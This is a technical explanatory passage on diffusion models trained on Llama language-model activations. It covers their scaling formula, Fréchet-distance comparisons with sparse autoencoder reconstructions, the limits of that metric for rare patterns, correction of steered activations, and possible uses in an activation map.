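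L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

where C is the amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations. The loss cannot reach zero, because many combinations of activation and noise give the same mixture. The formula puts this floor at 0.52, and halving the distance to it takes about 60 times as much computation. At the speed of the longest run, 60 times as much would take a single A100 almost a year.

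For the largest model, the formula gives a loss of about 0.76. To interpret this figure, it helps to know what a much simpler model could achieve. The best predictor that uses only the sample's mean and covariance (the table of variances and correlations) has a loss of

(π/2) × average of √λ

where the λ are the variances along the principal components of the rescaled vectors. If every λ is 1, the loss is 1.57. If a tenth of the components have a variance of 9.1 and the rest have 0.1, it is 0.92. A loss of 0.76 is therefore strong evidence that the activations do not spread equally in all directions. To find out whether the network learned anything beyond correlations, one would have to calculate this baseline from the actual variances, which requires no training.

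### Comparing generated and collected activations

People can look at a generated image and see whether it is realistic, but not at a generated activation vector. Luo and colleagues therefore compared 50,000 generated vectors with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance. If the two sets have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance tables Σ₁ and Σ₂, the usual formula is

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

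where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table. In one dimension this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The next table gives the results, with the distance between two sets of real activations as a lower bound.

| Set compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
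| Generated vectors, largest model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

Larger diffusion models did better. For Llama 1B, the distance fell from 0.68 with the smallest to 0.53 with the largest. The generated vectors were also closer to real activations than a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were, even though the autoencoder started from real activations and the diffusion model from noise. After subtracting the lower bound, the autoencoder's distance was 5.7 times the diffusion model's for Llama 1B but only 1.3 times for Llama 8B.

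The Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances, so two very different sets can have a distance of zero. For example, the distance is zero between a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which has most of its values between −1 and 1, and a set in which half the values are −1 and half are 1. A plain Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the real sample should therefore score close to the lower bound, and better than the diffusion model. The low distances show that the generated vectors have roughly the right average and correlations, but not that they form the right clusters.

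The comparison also penalises sparse autoencoders because their reconstructions are known to leave out part of the variation, which makes their covariances too small. They can still preserve a rare pattern well. Some of the diffusion model's distance may arise because its training data had a different distribution from the real vectors in the comparison. The model was trained on nearly every token in each document, while the real vectors came from one token per document.

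The plot of the first two principal components is an even weaker test. The sparse autoencoder's reconstructions also looked like real activations on such a plot, although their Fréchet distance was higher.

In a third test, the researchers put rebuilt vectors back into the language model and measured how much its loss increased. They mixed each real vector with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5), then used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the sparse autoencoder. This is good evidence that the language model can use the denoised vectors. But much of the original vector survives the mixing, so the test does not measure the quality of vectors made from pure noise. The result also depends on t, because at values close to 0 almost nothing needs rebuilding.

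Some evidence suggests that the diffusion model learned more than correlations. Luo and colleagues used single neurons inside it to predict 113 yes-or-no labels, such as whether a named athlete plays baseball. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. For Llama 8B, the diffusion model's neurons averaged 0.87, compared with 0.82 for Llama's own neurons and 0.76 for the sparse autoencoder's entries. Accuracy also rose with more training, as the loss improved. A Gaussian has no such internal neurons. However, useful features in the diffusion model do not guarantee that the vectors it generates include every pattern in the right proportion.

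### Missing patterns and invented vectors

A pattern that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 activations appears about five times in a comparison that uses 50,000. Suppose the fitted model never produces it. Along one direction, let ordinary activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let activations with the rare pattern lie at 10. Including the pattern raises the mean to 0.001 and the standard deviation to 1.005, so leaving it out adds about 0.000026 to the Fréchet distance.

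A fitted model can have a good Fréchet distance and still miss a tenth of all activations. If that tenth consists of a thousand equally rare patterns, each along its own perpendicular direction, missing them adds only about 0.026 to the distance. The smallest and largest models for Llama 1B differed by much more, 0.15 on the same scale.

A more direct test would use a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and compare how often each entry is active on generated and real vectors. An entry active on 1 in 10,000 vectors would appear about five times in a sample of 50,000, with a typical error of 45%. In a sample of 10 million, it would appear about 1,000 times, with an error of 3%. The test would check thousands of patterns separately instead of combining them into one number, but it cannot reveal that the generated vectors lack a pattern if the dictionary has no entry for it.

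Drawing more vectors from the fitted model does not fill gaps left by the original sample. In a sample of a billion tokens, a pattern found in 1 of every 10,000 tokens has about 100,000 examples, which is probably enough to learn from, while a pattern found once in a billion has about one. Generating a hundred billion vectors would add no information about the rarer pattern beyond that one example. If the sample contains only web text, patterns that appear only in conversations with users would also be missing from the generated vectors.

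A fitted model can also produce vectors that match no input. In this kind of diffusion model, the final vector changes continuously with the starting noise. If some starting points lead to one cluster and others to a separate cluster, any path between the two sets of starting points must include some that produce vectors in the gap. A well-trained model can make these vectors very rare but cannot rule them out.

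### Moving edited activations back

The main practical use so far is to repair activation vectors after steering. Luo and colleagues add the steering direction, mix the result with noise at t = 0.5, and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides small inconsistencies, and the model replaces them with values typical of real activations. Starting at a higher t gives a stronger correction but loses more of the intended change.

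The researchers measured the improvement in fluency mentioned earlier by steering Llama 8B with 500 randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder and having another language model rate the text. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. When they steered a chat version of the model towards an "evil" persona, the text scored 34 out of 100 for fluency at a steering strength of 2 without the correction, and the same at a strength of 3 with it.

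The persona experiment used the chat version of Llama 8B, but its diffusion model had learned from the original version, so a fitted model can be useful beyond the network that supplied its data. The diffusion model was less accurate on the chat version, however. In the test with rebuilt vectors, loss increased by 0.051 for the original model and by 0.086 for the chat version on the same text.

The correction does not distinguish damaged vectors from ones that are merely rare. Suppose the values along some direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and steering has moved a vector's value to 6. A perfect model of that bell curve would bring it back to about 4.2 on average. It would do the same to a real activation at 6 if the training sample had contained nothing similar. The method is therefore unsuitable for cleaning a sample before looking for rare patterns.

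### Using generated vectors in a map

An atlas could use generated vectors instead of collected ones, but Luo and colleagues see the value of their work mainly in the trained model rather than in its samples. One reason to agree is that generating vectors takes much more computation than collecting them. Generating a vector with 1,000 steps means running a 3.3-billion-parameter network 1,000 times, while collecting one takes a single pass of a token through a language model of about 1 billion parameters. Generation therefore takes roughly 3,300 times as much computation, or 66 times as much with 20 steps, so it makes sense only when suitable inputs are unavailable.

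A generated vector also doesn't come from any passage of text, so to label a cell, a researcher would have to show the passages that produced the nearest real activations or use a decoder. A decoder is no more reliable on generated vectors than on averages.

A map that combines generated vectors with new real ones would be a more useful test of the fitted model. If both sets have the same distribution and are the same size, a cell with 500 vectors should contain about 250 generated ones, and rarely fewer than 228 or more than 272. A cell with only real vectors would suggest that the model misses some of the network's activations, and a cell with only generated vectors would suggest that it may produce activations the network doesn't. The researcher should then check the distances in the original space.

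Even a perfect match would cover only part of what the language model does. The diffusion model treats each token's vector separately, so its samples do not show how activations change across a sentence. It also covers one layer at a time. Luo and colleagues trained another version on all 16 layers of Llama 1B, but it matched the middle layer less closely, with a Fréchet distance of 0.66 compared with 0.55 for a model trained on that layer alone.

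They also suggest that a high loss could flag unusual activations. This may be more useful for a map than generating vectors. A researcher could run the diffusion model on a large collection of real activations and display those with the highest loss separately, as with farthest-point choices. Some would be errors or ordinary vectors the model had learned poorly, but each would come with the text that produced it, so a reader could check.
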